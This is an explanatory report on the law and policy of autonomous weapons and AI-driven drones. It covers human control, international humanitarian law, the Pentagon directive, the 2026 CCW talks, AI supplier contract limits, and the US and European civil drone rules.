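The strongest argument for control through design and mission limits is that people often judge better before an attack than during it. Before launch, a commander may have hours to study a map and consult a lawyer, while an operator during an attack may have only a minute and a blurred picture. The commander can restrict the weapon to one type of target, a small area and a short time. Anti-missile weapons on ships already work much like this. Despite the criticism of Patriot, Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against a mass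 missile attack, because operators who had to approve each shot could be overwhelmed.

The Tornado shootdown supports this argument too. The British inquiry thought that Patriot's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Narrower criteria might have saved the Tornado without anyone in the battery having to notice a mistake.

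In 2011 the British defence ministry argued that a drone could legally fire without human approval if its software could be shown to assess the principles of international humanitarian law properly. The ministry expected distinction and proportionality to be particularly difficult for a machine. The campaign group Article 36, which quotes the ministry's document, objects that this argument treats a moral judgement as a technical problem.

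Limits on area and time also depend on the commander predicting what will happen within them. A family is unlikely to drive into one square kilometre during a ten-minute search, but a commander can't know who will be in 100 square kilometres over ten hours. These limits can't stop a weapon from attacking a soldier who surrenders after launch. They may therefore be enough for a ship defending itself against missiles on the open sea, but an attack on people in or near a town needs someone who can see who is there and call it off.

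### Whether machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers

Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue that machines may make fewer mistakes than frightened or tired soldiers. The loss of Iran Air flight 655 seems to support this argument. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship in the Strait of Hormuz, fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship.

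Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct output. Ding puts more blame on the design. The display didn't directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to work it out from successive altitudes during combat. Aegis may also have reassigned the airliner's tracking number to a navy aircraft that was coming in to land.

People still fire on friendly aircraft by mistake. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack, according to U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter may have fired the missiles, though US officials have not publicly confirmed this.

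None of these cases shows that machines make fewer mistakes than people. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements (18%) in the 2003 invasion of Iraq were against friendly aircraft, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. A fair comparison would need the rate for people defending the same airspace against the same missiles. The result probably also depends on the task, since a machine could be better than a soldier at identifying aircraft but worse at recognising surrender.

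Even a machine that makes fewer mistakes than a person need not decide alone. A weapon could be set to fire only when a person and a machine both judge the target hostile. If each wrongly judges one friendly aircraft in 100 hostile, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about only one in 10,000. But the weapon will also fail to fire at more real enemies. If each recognises 95% of them, both will recognise only about 90%. This rule might have saved flight 655 if Aegis had used its own altitude data to judge the aircraft. It would not have saved the Tornado, because almost everything the Patriot crew knew about the aircraft came from the software they were supposed to check.

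## Rules for armed drones

No treaty in force in December 2026 deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and the EU's AI Act excludes military systems. A drone that chooses its own targets still comes under the general law of war and the internal rules of the military that flies it. A contract with the company that supplied its AI sometimes adds limits.

### A van that looks like an ammunition truck

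Most of the relevant law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine. The United States has not, but it accepts that the basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution bind it.

Suppose a drone searches a road for enemy ammunition trucks and destroys a van in which a family is moving house.

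Distinction means an attacker may target only fighters and military objectives. The van was neither, but a mistake doesn't automatically break the rule. Lawyers generally ask whether the attacker's belief was reasonable, given the information available at the time. Under the protocol, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must assume that they are, so a commander could hardly defend software set to fire at 60% confidence.

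The protocol also forbids indiscriminate attacks, such as those with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target. Whether the drone is such a weapon depends a good deal on where and when it flies. Suppose its software recognises 90% of ammunition trucks and mistakes 2% of vans for them:

| | Busy road by day | Same road during a night curfew |
|---|---|---|
| Ammunition trucks present | 5 | 5 |
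| Civilian vans present | 200 | 10 |
| Trucks attacked | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Vans attacked | 4 | 0.2 |
| Share of attacks that hit a van | 47% | 4% |

It would be hard to argue that the daytime mission distinguishes between trucks and vans. The night mission is much easier to defend, although it uses the same drone and software. The law sets no maximum error rate, so a lawyer could still object to 4%.

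Proportionality means weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. A drone that has misidentified its target can't do this properly, because it would count the van's destruction as a military gain and the family as soldiers, however well its programmers had written the rest of the calculation. The commander can weigh them better before launch by using the error rates. If each van carried three people, the daytime mission would kill about 12 civilians to destroy four or five trucks.

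Precaution requires the people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military. If the drone has a working video link, an operator can look at the van first, and not looking is hard to justify. If jamming makes that impossible, the commander could wait for the curfew or program the drone to abandon its attack when the link drops. A drone with no link, like those in the reported test near Bakhmut, can abandon an attack only if its software detects the mistake.

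Before any of this, Article 36 of the protocol requires a state to check whether a new weapon's use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. (The campaign group Article 36 takes its name from this rule.) For this drone, reviewers would want to know its error rates at night, in dust and against decoys. They could then approve it only for roads closed to civilians.

These reviews are weak mainly because each state judges its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. It is also unclear when a software update creates a "new" weapon. If retraining raised the error rate for vans from 2% to 10%, the night mission would hit one van for every four or five trucks, and the original review would be badly out of date.

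### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, doesn't ban them. It sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets. If an operator is watching and can stop it, the directive calls it "operator-supervised" but still classes it as autonomous.

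Autonomous weapons normally need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the reviewers are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research official's place. Several kinds of weapon are exempt:

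| Weapon | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that keeps following a truck its pilot selected after the video link fails | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone that searches an area for rocket launchers and attacks any it finds | Autonomous | Yes |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while the crew watches | Operator-supervised | No, because it defends a crewed ship against objects |
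| The same gun, set to select and fire at people | Operator-supervised | Yes |
| Drone that finds and jams enemy radars by itself | Autonomous | No, because it uses non-lethal, non-physical force against objects |

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons applies only if the weapon has no autonomous mode. A gun like DevDroid's, whose maker says it could enable automatic fire, might therefore need review in the United States even with that mode switched off. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but can't waive the legal review.

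The directive's written testing requirements are demanding. Developers have to test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more instructions from the operator. Developers must also minimise the chance and consequences of unintended attacks. However, the directive sets no maximum error rate, so the reviewers have to decide whether an error rate of 2% for vans is acceptable.

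Whether a drone counts as semi-autonomous also depends on what it means for an operator to "select" a target. If an AI suggests 200 targets and an officer approves them all in ten minutes, the drones that then attack those targets are formally semi-autonomous, and no senior official has to review the drones. A drone that finds one launcher in an empty desert is autonomous and needs two reviews, though it may well be less dangerous to civilians.

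### The directive in 2026

The directive appears to still be in force as of December 2026. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for updating the definitions rather than replacing them, because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A modest update could address the case of the officer who approves 200 targets, for example by requiring enough time and information to judge each one. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, but it must notify Congress of changes.

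Other decisions in 2026 put pressure on the Pentagon to move faster. In June President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to speed up their adoption of AI (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to create a post to manage its unmanned systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). The reviews still apply, but the instruction to adopt AI faster may make officials more willing to call a need urgent and waive them.

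On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone projects under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November with the timetable:

- by 4 December 2026, guidance to the forces, including on careers in robotics
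- by 31 December, talks with Congress about the command's powers, including over buying equipment
- by 7 January 2027, the nomination of a commander
- by 1 October 2027, the command's initial operating capability

A new command of this kind needs legislation. According to the memo, if Congress doesn't pass any, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. The command's mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned systems quickly, and none of the milestones concerns the review of autonomous weapons. The senior reviewers sit outside the planned command, so this isn't necessarily a problem. But they would probably have many more weapons to review, and faster reviews may be less careful.

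### How Britain's rules compare

Britain also avoids a fixed rule about approving each attack. It asks for "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean watching the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. Either country's policy could therefore allow the desert patrol.

The two countries differ more in their procedures. The American directive says which officials must approve an autonomous weapon and which weapons are exempt. Britain's policy is less specific about this, but Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, a treaty that requires it to review every new weapon, including semi-autonomous ones. The United States also carries out legal reviews, but under its own policy, which it could change more easily than a treaty.

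British military drones also need to be safe to fly. Dransfield's *Drone Regulations* explains that the Military Aviation Authority scales its rules to the risk posed by each type of drone, from hand-launched quadcopters to large reconnaissance aircraft. It regulates drones differently from crewed aircraft because they have nobody on board to protect. These rules reduce the danger of a drone falling on someone but don't address whether it attacks the right target.

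### What states sought in Geneva

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. States can add protocols on particular kinds of weapon, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. A 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them. By May 2026, 111 states had joined it, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the official conference documents. The most recent protocol dates from 2003.

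In 2023 the member states asked a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group's working draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

The experts agreed on a final version on 4 September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, the definition excludes weapons for which the people planning or carrying out the attack decide the specific target and timing. That would probably exclude last-mile targeting, in which the pilot picks the object. For weapons that meet the definition, states should limit the types of target and the mission's size, duration and area, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias. People can't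 transfer their responsibility to a machine.

States then had to decide what to do with these elements at the CCW's review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 20 November. They had several proposals in front of them:

| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
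| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| **Adopted mandate** | **An instrument of undecided legal status** | **Report in 2028** | **10 days a year** |

The seven states were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Schialer was due to chair the committee that would handle the mandate. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes the draft as a one-year extension of the seven states' timetable.

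Most governments wanted to go further than the conference did. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries, including China, abstained. But an "instrument" can be non-binding, so a country could vote yes without wanting a treaty. The count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* is a better measure of support for a treaty. It comes from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for one, and may be slightly high, since Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

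### The mandate they adopted

The CCW decides by consensus, so any one state can block a proposal. The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It also failed to adopt its agenda or rules of procedure.

The experts received a two-year mandate to draft, by consensus, an instrument on how IHL applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should put it into practice. The mandate doesn't use the word "negotiate". The group must consider how existing law applies, what measures would help states follow it, and whether the law needs to be written down in more detail or developed further. Its 2028 report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. In 2027 the group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September.

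Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports opposite reactions to the mandate. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. The mandate is some progress, because the experts will now draft the instrument itself and not just a list of elements. But the consensus rule still applies, so the United States or Russia could block a binding protocol again in 2028.

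Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate it outside the CCW, as other groups of states did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A majority could then adopt strong rules without American or Russian consent, but neither country joined the two earlier treaties.

### The case for a binding treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law was not written with automated targeting in mind and that states have discussed the matter long enough. In September 2025 Brazil told the experts, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft elements were a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The seven states argued before the conference that governments should settle their remaining disagreements in negotiations instead of repeating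 the same discussion.

Waiting also has a drawback for these states, because armies are already buying more autonomous drones. Their best precedent is the blinding laser protocol, in which the CCW banned a weapon before armies depended on it. Autonomous drones are probably harder to ban, because few armies needed blinding lasers, whereas Ukraine and Russia both have a strong reason to want drones that still work under jamming.

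### The case that existing law is enough

In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It preferred a non-binding document, which states could use without waiting for ratification and revise as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armed forces use them properly. Russia likewise held that IHL already governs these weapons. Jurist reports that an earlier Russian paper called for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests.

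The van example partly supports this view. Existing law already gives strong grounds for forbidding the daytime mission, and a new treaty would add little to them. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was reportedly looking for propane tanks at a petrol station in a city. If that is right, the attack raises serious questions under the existing rules. A new protocol wouldn't bind Russia if Russia refused to join it.

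The general duties depend on someone knowing that the software mistakes 2% of vans for trucks, but they don't specify how to measure that rate or how high it can be before a mission becomes illegal. More detailed rules on testing would help even if they weren't binding, although a government that is losing a war can more easily ignore voluntary rules than binding ones.

Japan has made a more practical argument for rules that the major military powers accept. Its government said in 2024 that it wanted effective rules instead of legally binding ones, and that states with advanced technology had to take part. A treaty without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan but not its neighbours. This is a serious objection to a complete ban, but a weaker one to a rule against lethal weapons that work entirely without human involvement, which Japan says it has no intention of developing.

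### The case for banning some weapons and limiting others

The two-tier approach concerns what the rules should contain, so it is compatible with a binding treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, supports both. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users can't predict, and restrict the rest. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. It had also criticised the experts' elements for confirming general principles but including no agreed bans. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support, but the final text omitted it.

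A ban on targeting people would cover the drones near Bakhmut, at least when they attacked soldiers. It would also greatly reduce the danger to medics and surrendering soldiers, because no machine could choose them as targets. Weapons that shoot down missiles could stay legal within limits.

But the ban wouldn't have saved the family in the van, because that drone was looking for vehicles. Their safety would depend on a second-tier rule, such as one allowing these drones to operate only where there are few civilian vehicles.

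The ban on unpredictable weapons would be harder to write. Nobody can predict everything a neural network will do, so a strict version might forbid nearly every drone that uses one for vision. A looser version might only require the user to know roughly how often the drone makes mistakes in the places where it will fly. The looser version seems more workable, but states would have to agree on how much testing is enough.

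### What an AI supplier can refuse

A company that supplies AI can rule out some uses in its contract. In early 2026 Anthropic's models were running on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the Pentagon wanted the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic accepted most military uses but refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that the law already set the limits, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto lawful military decisions.

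On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. The same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said also ruled out using its models to direct autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

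Both sides had a point. Anthropic knew more than its customer about how its models fail, and tests of language models as drone planners support the company's doubts about reliability. But voters can't remove a company's chief executive, and a military would be difficult to run if its rules varied by supplier.

Contract terms also cover only a small share of armed drones. The small vision models on most of them often come from free software, so there may be no supplier who could refuse to provide them. The terms matter more for large language models that help plan missions or suggest targets, but a military can still look for another supplier.

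### Armed police drones

The law of war doesn't apply to ordinary policing. In war, a soldier may attack an enemy soldier who is asleep. Police may generally use lethal force only against someone who poses a serious threat, and the UN's 1990 principles on police firearms allow intentional killing only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. A military drone can look for a type of vehicle, but a police drone would have to judge what a person was about to do, which is much harder for software.

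A drone also weakens the usual justification for police shootings. Officers often fire because they believe their own lives are in danger, but a drone's operator may be several streets away. The operator could usually wait, unless the suspect was threatening someone else. In Dallas in 2016, police used a remote-controlled robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. People made that decision, so the case is a precedent only for armed robots under human control.

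Since 2018, federal law has banned flying a drone that carries a dangerous weapon without authorisation from the FAA, the aviation regulator. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015, though its law left room for less lethal ones, such as tear gas. Guariglia (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, therefore goes slightly too far in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* by saying that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots.

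But Guariglia is right that the protection is weak. The federal rule lets an aviation regulator grant exceptions, and it doesn't cover robots on the ground. A state law could close both gaps by banning weapons on all police robots, whether they fly or not. If lawmakers wanted an exception for emergencies such as the one in Dallas, they could require a named officer to decide on each use of force.

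## Rules for civil drones

Civil aviation law authorises aircraft, the people or companies that fly them, and types of flight. An official who approves a delivery route asks how heavy the drone is, who runs it and how many people live under the route. Neither American nor European drone law has a separate approval for the software that decides where the drone lands, so a bad decision by the AI usually has legal consequences only because of what the drone then does.

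### Part 107 and its waivers

Most commercial drones under 55 pounds in the United States fly under Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, which took effect in 2016. Part 107 relies on a person, the remote pilot, who must pass a knowledge test, keep the drone in sight, fly one drone at a time and generally stay below 400 feet. eCFR's *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command* makes the remote pilot directly responsible for the flight and gives the pilot the final say over it. The pilot must also make sure the drone will pose no undue hazard to other people if it goes out of control.

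Part 107 doesn't regulate which software a pilot uses, so the autopilot may include a neural network as long as the pilot can still direct the drone.

A pilot can apply for a waiver to exceed one of these limits. The FAA's *Part 107 Waivers* lists the rules that the agency can waive, including those on line of sight and on flying several drones at once. One FAA certificate from 2026 waives both, along with the limits on flying over people and moving vehicles. Applicants have to explain how the flights will stay safe, so the FAA can ask about the AI, but outsiders often find it hard to tell whether it did. DroneXL (2026) reports that the drone maker Skydio won approval for one pilot to oversee four drones, after similar approvals for the Las Vegas police and the New York Power Authority. The FAA's main question was whether the pilot could handle the workload, but the announcement didn't include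 the conditions of the waivers.

Waivers also take a lot of paperwork. Pilot Institute, a drone training school, gives the example of a pipeline company that needs 20 waivers to keep its inspections going. Companies with larger delivery operations can fly under Part 135, the rules for small airlines, but they need exemptions from requirements written for aircraft with a pilot on board.

### Part 108 is still a proposal

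Part 108 would replace most of these waivers with standard rules for flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), in which no pilot can see the drone directly. The FAA proposed the rule on 7 August 2025 and missed Congress's 16-month deadline to finish it, which passed on 7 December 2026. According to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations on the morning of 8 December, and had been there since 10 July. It therefore has no start date, and companies still have to use the older approval routes.

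The FAA's proposal would move most of a pilot's work to software. DroneXL (2025) quotes the FAA's explanation that flight is shifting from "human-controlled" to "systems-controlled" aircraft, so responsibility should shift from individuals to organisations. The company would be responsible for complying with the rules and would appoint an operations supervisor with final authority over safety. No one, including the supervisor, would need a pilot's certificate.

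A flight coordinator would watch the drones and step in if necessary. The coordinator could order a change of speed, height or heading by pressing a button, but could not fly the drone with a joystick. DroneXL points out that a coordinator would be compulsory only if the manufacturer's instructions called for one. If the FAA accepted instructions without this requirement, a drone could legally fly with nobody watching it.

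The FAA would also have to approve each area of operation. The conditions get stricter as the number of people nearby rises. These are Pilot Institute's summaries of the five categories:

| Category | People nearby | Main added condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No group of 10 or more within a mile | Stay 50 feet from people not involved in the flight |
| 2 | A group of 10 or more within a mile | No use of certain unlicensed radio links |
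| 3 | A group of 25 or more within a mile | Plan flights so that they don't conflict with other drones |
| 4 | A group of 100 or more within half a mile | Hold a full operating certificate |
| 5 | A group of 2,500 or more within half a mile | Detect and avoid aircraft that don't broadcast their position |

A delivery company could run up to 100 drones in the first three categories with a permit. A certificate would require a more thorough FAA review and a safety management system.

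Questions about the AI would arise mainly when the manufacturer seeks approval for the aircraft. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. Manufacturers would instead test them against standards agreed by the industry and accepted by the FAA, then declare that the drones comply. The FAA could inspect the test data. Whether anyone checks how the drone chooses a landing site therefore depends largely on whether an industry standard includes a test for it.

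### Other aircraft and the need for cameras

The most disputed provision of Part 108 concerns right of way. Drones must currently give way to all crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would have to give way to a Part 108 drone in some places. The exceptions include crewed aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and those over the most densely populated areas (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA reopened public comment on the subject in January 2026. AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts.

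The choice of rule affects how much a drone's safety depends on AI. A simple program can work out how far away a broadcasting aircraft is. To avoid a glider that broadcasts nothing, a drone needs radar, microphones or cameras, and the software that recognises a glider in a camera image is usually a learned model. AOPA's version would protect more pilots but would also put more AI into the safety function, where standards for AI are weakest.

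### One coordinator and many drones

Part 108 sets no general limit on how many drones one coordinator can oversee. The manufacturer would state a ratio in its manual, and the FAA would judge proposals case by case.

The right number of drones per coordinator depends on how often the drones need attention at the same moment. Suppose each drone makes four deliveries an hour at random times, and the coordinator wants to watch the last 15 seconds of every descent. With four drones, about 10% of descents would overlap with another. With 20 drones, about 47% would, and the coordinator would have to choose which one to watch. Software could space out the deliveries, but a change in the wind could still leave all 20 drones needing somewhere to land at once.

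### Europe's three categories

European Union law sorts drone flights by risk, under a regulation from 2019:

- The open category is for low-risk flights, such as filming a field. The drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay in sight and normally fly below 120 metres. The operator needs no permission for the flight.
- The specific category is for flights that break one of those limits. The operator normally needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority, based on a risk assessment.
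- The certified category is for the riskiest flights, such as carrying passengers. The drone and the operator both need certificates, much as in an airline.

A BVLOS parcel delivery normally belongs in the specific category. The usual risk assessment is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which a group of national aviation authorities called JARUS developed. Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels in a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre. Its drone is 2 metres across, has a top speed of 25 metres per second, and flies in uncontrolled airspace at a height of 100 metres. Under version 2.5 of SORA, from 2024, the assessment would go roughly like this:

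| Step | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Initial ground risk | A drone of up to 3 metres over fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre | 6 |
| Credit for shelter | Most people are indoors, where a small drone is unlikely to hurt them | 5 |
| Credit for a parachute | It softens the impact, if the company can show that it works | 4 |
| Air risk | Low-level flight in uncontrolled airspace over a built-up area | Class c, on a scale from a to d |
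| Assurance level | Ground risk 4 combined with air risk c | IV, on a scale from I to VI |

The assurance level determines how much evidence the company must supply about its drone, staff and procedures. Each higher level reduces how often the operation may go out of control by roughly a factor of ten. At level IV, the target is about once in 10,000 flight hours. The company could support a claim to meet this target with about 30,000 failure-free hours. If the company could show that very few aircraft fly so low over the suburb, the air risk would fall to b and the assurance level to III.

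In principle the target covers AI errors, since a drone that lands in the wrong place because of such an error is as dangerous as one with a broken motor. But SORA was not designed to examine neural networks, and it has no separate score for training data quality or for how the model behaves in unfamiliar conditions.

### EASA's rules for machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working on that gap since it published its first AI roadmap in 2020. EASA divides AI into three levels. Level 1 assists a person, level 2 works in a team with a person, and level 3 acts with little or no human supervision. Under EASA's guidance for the first two levels, last revised in 2024, developers should define the conditions in which a model will work, check that the training data covers them, and show that the model performs well on data it hasn't seen. The aircraft should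 also detect when it is outside those conditions.

This would address several flaws that SORA can miss, but the guidance isn't binding. In November 2025 EASA proposed turning much of it into formal specifications, again for levels 1 and 2. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. A drone that picks its own landing site with nobody watching would be at level 3, so even the proposed specifications would not cover it. The EU's AI Act mostly leaves aircraft to aviation law, so it doesn't directly fill the gap.

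### Britain's new drone unit

Britain kept the European categories after leaving the EU, and its Civil Aviation Authority uses its own version of SORA. In the Budget of 28 October 2026 the government announced a drone regulation unit, to be led by the Ministry of Defence, to reduce regulatory barriers and make testing easier. A planned Regulation for Growth Bill would let ministers temporarily change rules for trials under strict controls, and a successful trial could lead to a permanent change. *Defence takes focus in UK Budget’s £400m drone commitment* (Browning, 2026) notes that the government has not yet said how the unit will work or which rules it could change.

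Trials can supply evidence that simulators can't. But a ministry that wants to buy drones quickly might treat a record that is good enough for a test range in Wales as good enough for deliveries over Cardiff. Military needs come first in the government's plans, but the results could also affect civil flights because some companies sell to both markets. Windracers, for example, designed its ULTRA cargo drone for humanitarian deliveries, and Ukraine has since used it for military resupply.

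### AI in air traffic management

The FAA is also buying AI for its own use. On 22 June 2026 it announced a 12-year, $875 million contract with Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, for new traffic management software. One part, called SMART, predicts congestion before aircraft take off. According to DroneXL's *FAA Awards SMART Air Traffic Contract to Air Space Intelligence* (2026), the FAA planned to start using it in the autumn. The company says its existing product touches more than 40% of US air traffic, but DroneXL points out that this figure counts the flights its customers handle, and that dispatchers needn't follow the program's advice.

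SMART is designed to manage the flow of airliners, so Parts 107 and 108, which govern drones and their operators, don't apply to it. Part 146, the companion to Part 108, would cover companies that sell data services to drone operators. The rules that do apply to SMART are mostly the FAA's own. The agency's air traffic branch has to assess the safety risks of changes to its systems, and a separate FAA office oversees that branch. This general process predates modern machine learning.

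Since SMART flags congestion for people to deal with, a wrong prediction would usually cause a delay. But it could become a safety problem if controllers came to rely on SMART and it missed a surge of traffic. The FAA is SMART's customer, user and regulator, so it would help if someone outside the agency could compare the predictions with what happened.

### A crowd mistaken for a landing site

Suppose a delivery drone meets a strong headwind and no longer has enough battery to get home. Its software looks for somewhere to land. In a park below, 1,000 people are sitting on blankets watching a film, but the drone's vision model classifies the scene as empty grass. The drone lands among them and injures two people. It never left its approved area, all its parts worked, and the company's staff had the required training.

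| Rules | What was probably broken | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Part 107 with a BVLOS waiver | The limit on flying over people | The waiver may allow it, and a pilot may break rules as far as an emergency requires |
| Part 108, as proposed | The ban on flying over open-air assemblies | The proposal doesn't define an assembly |
| EU specific category | The conditions of the authorisation, if they exclude assemblies of people | EU law counts a gathering as an assembly only if people are too tightly packed to move away |

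The American emergency exception probably wouldn't excuse the landing if there was an empty field nearby, because the drone wouldn't have needed to land on people. AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* explains that under Part 108 the FAA would decide case by case what counts as an assembly, and that a busy beach or picnic area could qualify. An audience of 1,000 would very likely qualify. The answer is less clear in Europe. In a one-hectare park, each person would have about 10 square metres and could probably leave, so the operator may not have broken any rule about crowds.

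The misreading itself is not the offence in any of the three cases. The manufacturer would be at fault under Part 108 if the drone fell short of the standard the manufacturer had declared. But the drone might have fully met that standard if the required tests covered landings on lawns and car parks, but never on a lawn covered with blankets. General bans on careless or reckless flying could apply if the company had known about the problem, for example from an earlier incident, and kept flying.

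The SORA assessment could also have missed the danger. On a population map with squares one kilometre wide, the audience would raise the density from 3,000 to 4,000 people per square kilometre, which leaves the ground risk at 6. Measured over the park alone, the density is 100,000 and the initial ground risk is 8. The credits for shelter and a parachute do little to reduce this, because the audience is outdoors and a parachute doesn't open when a drone lands deliberately with its propellers spinning. Without the credits, a ground risk of 8 is too high for the specific category.

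The simplest remedy would be for the authority to require the company, as a condition of the flight, to check for public events each day and choose emergency landing sites in advance. The Part 108 proposal would partly do this by requiring operators to identify hazards along their routes. They would also have to report unplanned landings, so the FAA would at least learn about this one.

### Should the rules judge only results?

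Regulators call rules like Part 108 "performance-based" because they state what the drone and its operator must achieve and leave companies to work out how. The Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, says the proposal will give companies a clear and predictable path to routine flights. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from AUVSI, the main American drone industry association, argues that the current patchwork of waivers and exemptions has slowed innovation.

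Safety is also a good reason for this approach. A rule that required a particular kind of neural network would be out of date within a year or two. If a rule requires only that the drone not land on people, one company can train a better vision model while another delivers only to fenced landing pads, and the fenced pads may well be safer.

Many critics object to how little the proposal requires of people. DroneXL (2025) reports Pilot Institute's complaint that airline dispatchers need a certificate and 200 hours of training, while flight coordinators would need five hours' experience with the model of drone and take no standard test. DroneUp, a drone services company, opposes removing the remote pilot. According to DLA Piper (2025), industry groups and many operators also object to the loss of manual control. Pilot Institute earns money by training pilots, but the comparison with dispatchers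 is fair, since a coordinator may be the only person able to stop a bad landing.

Manual control would probably have made little difference in the park. A coordinator who saw the crowd on a video feed could have pressed a button to make the drone climb or change heading, but one watching 19 other drones might have missed the crowd even with a joystick. Testing how well coordinators notice such mistakes at the manufacturer's proposed ratio of drones to coordinators would be more useful than a joystick or a written exam.

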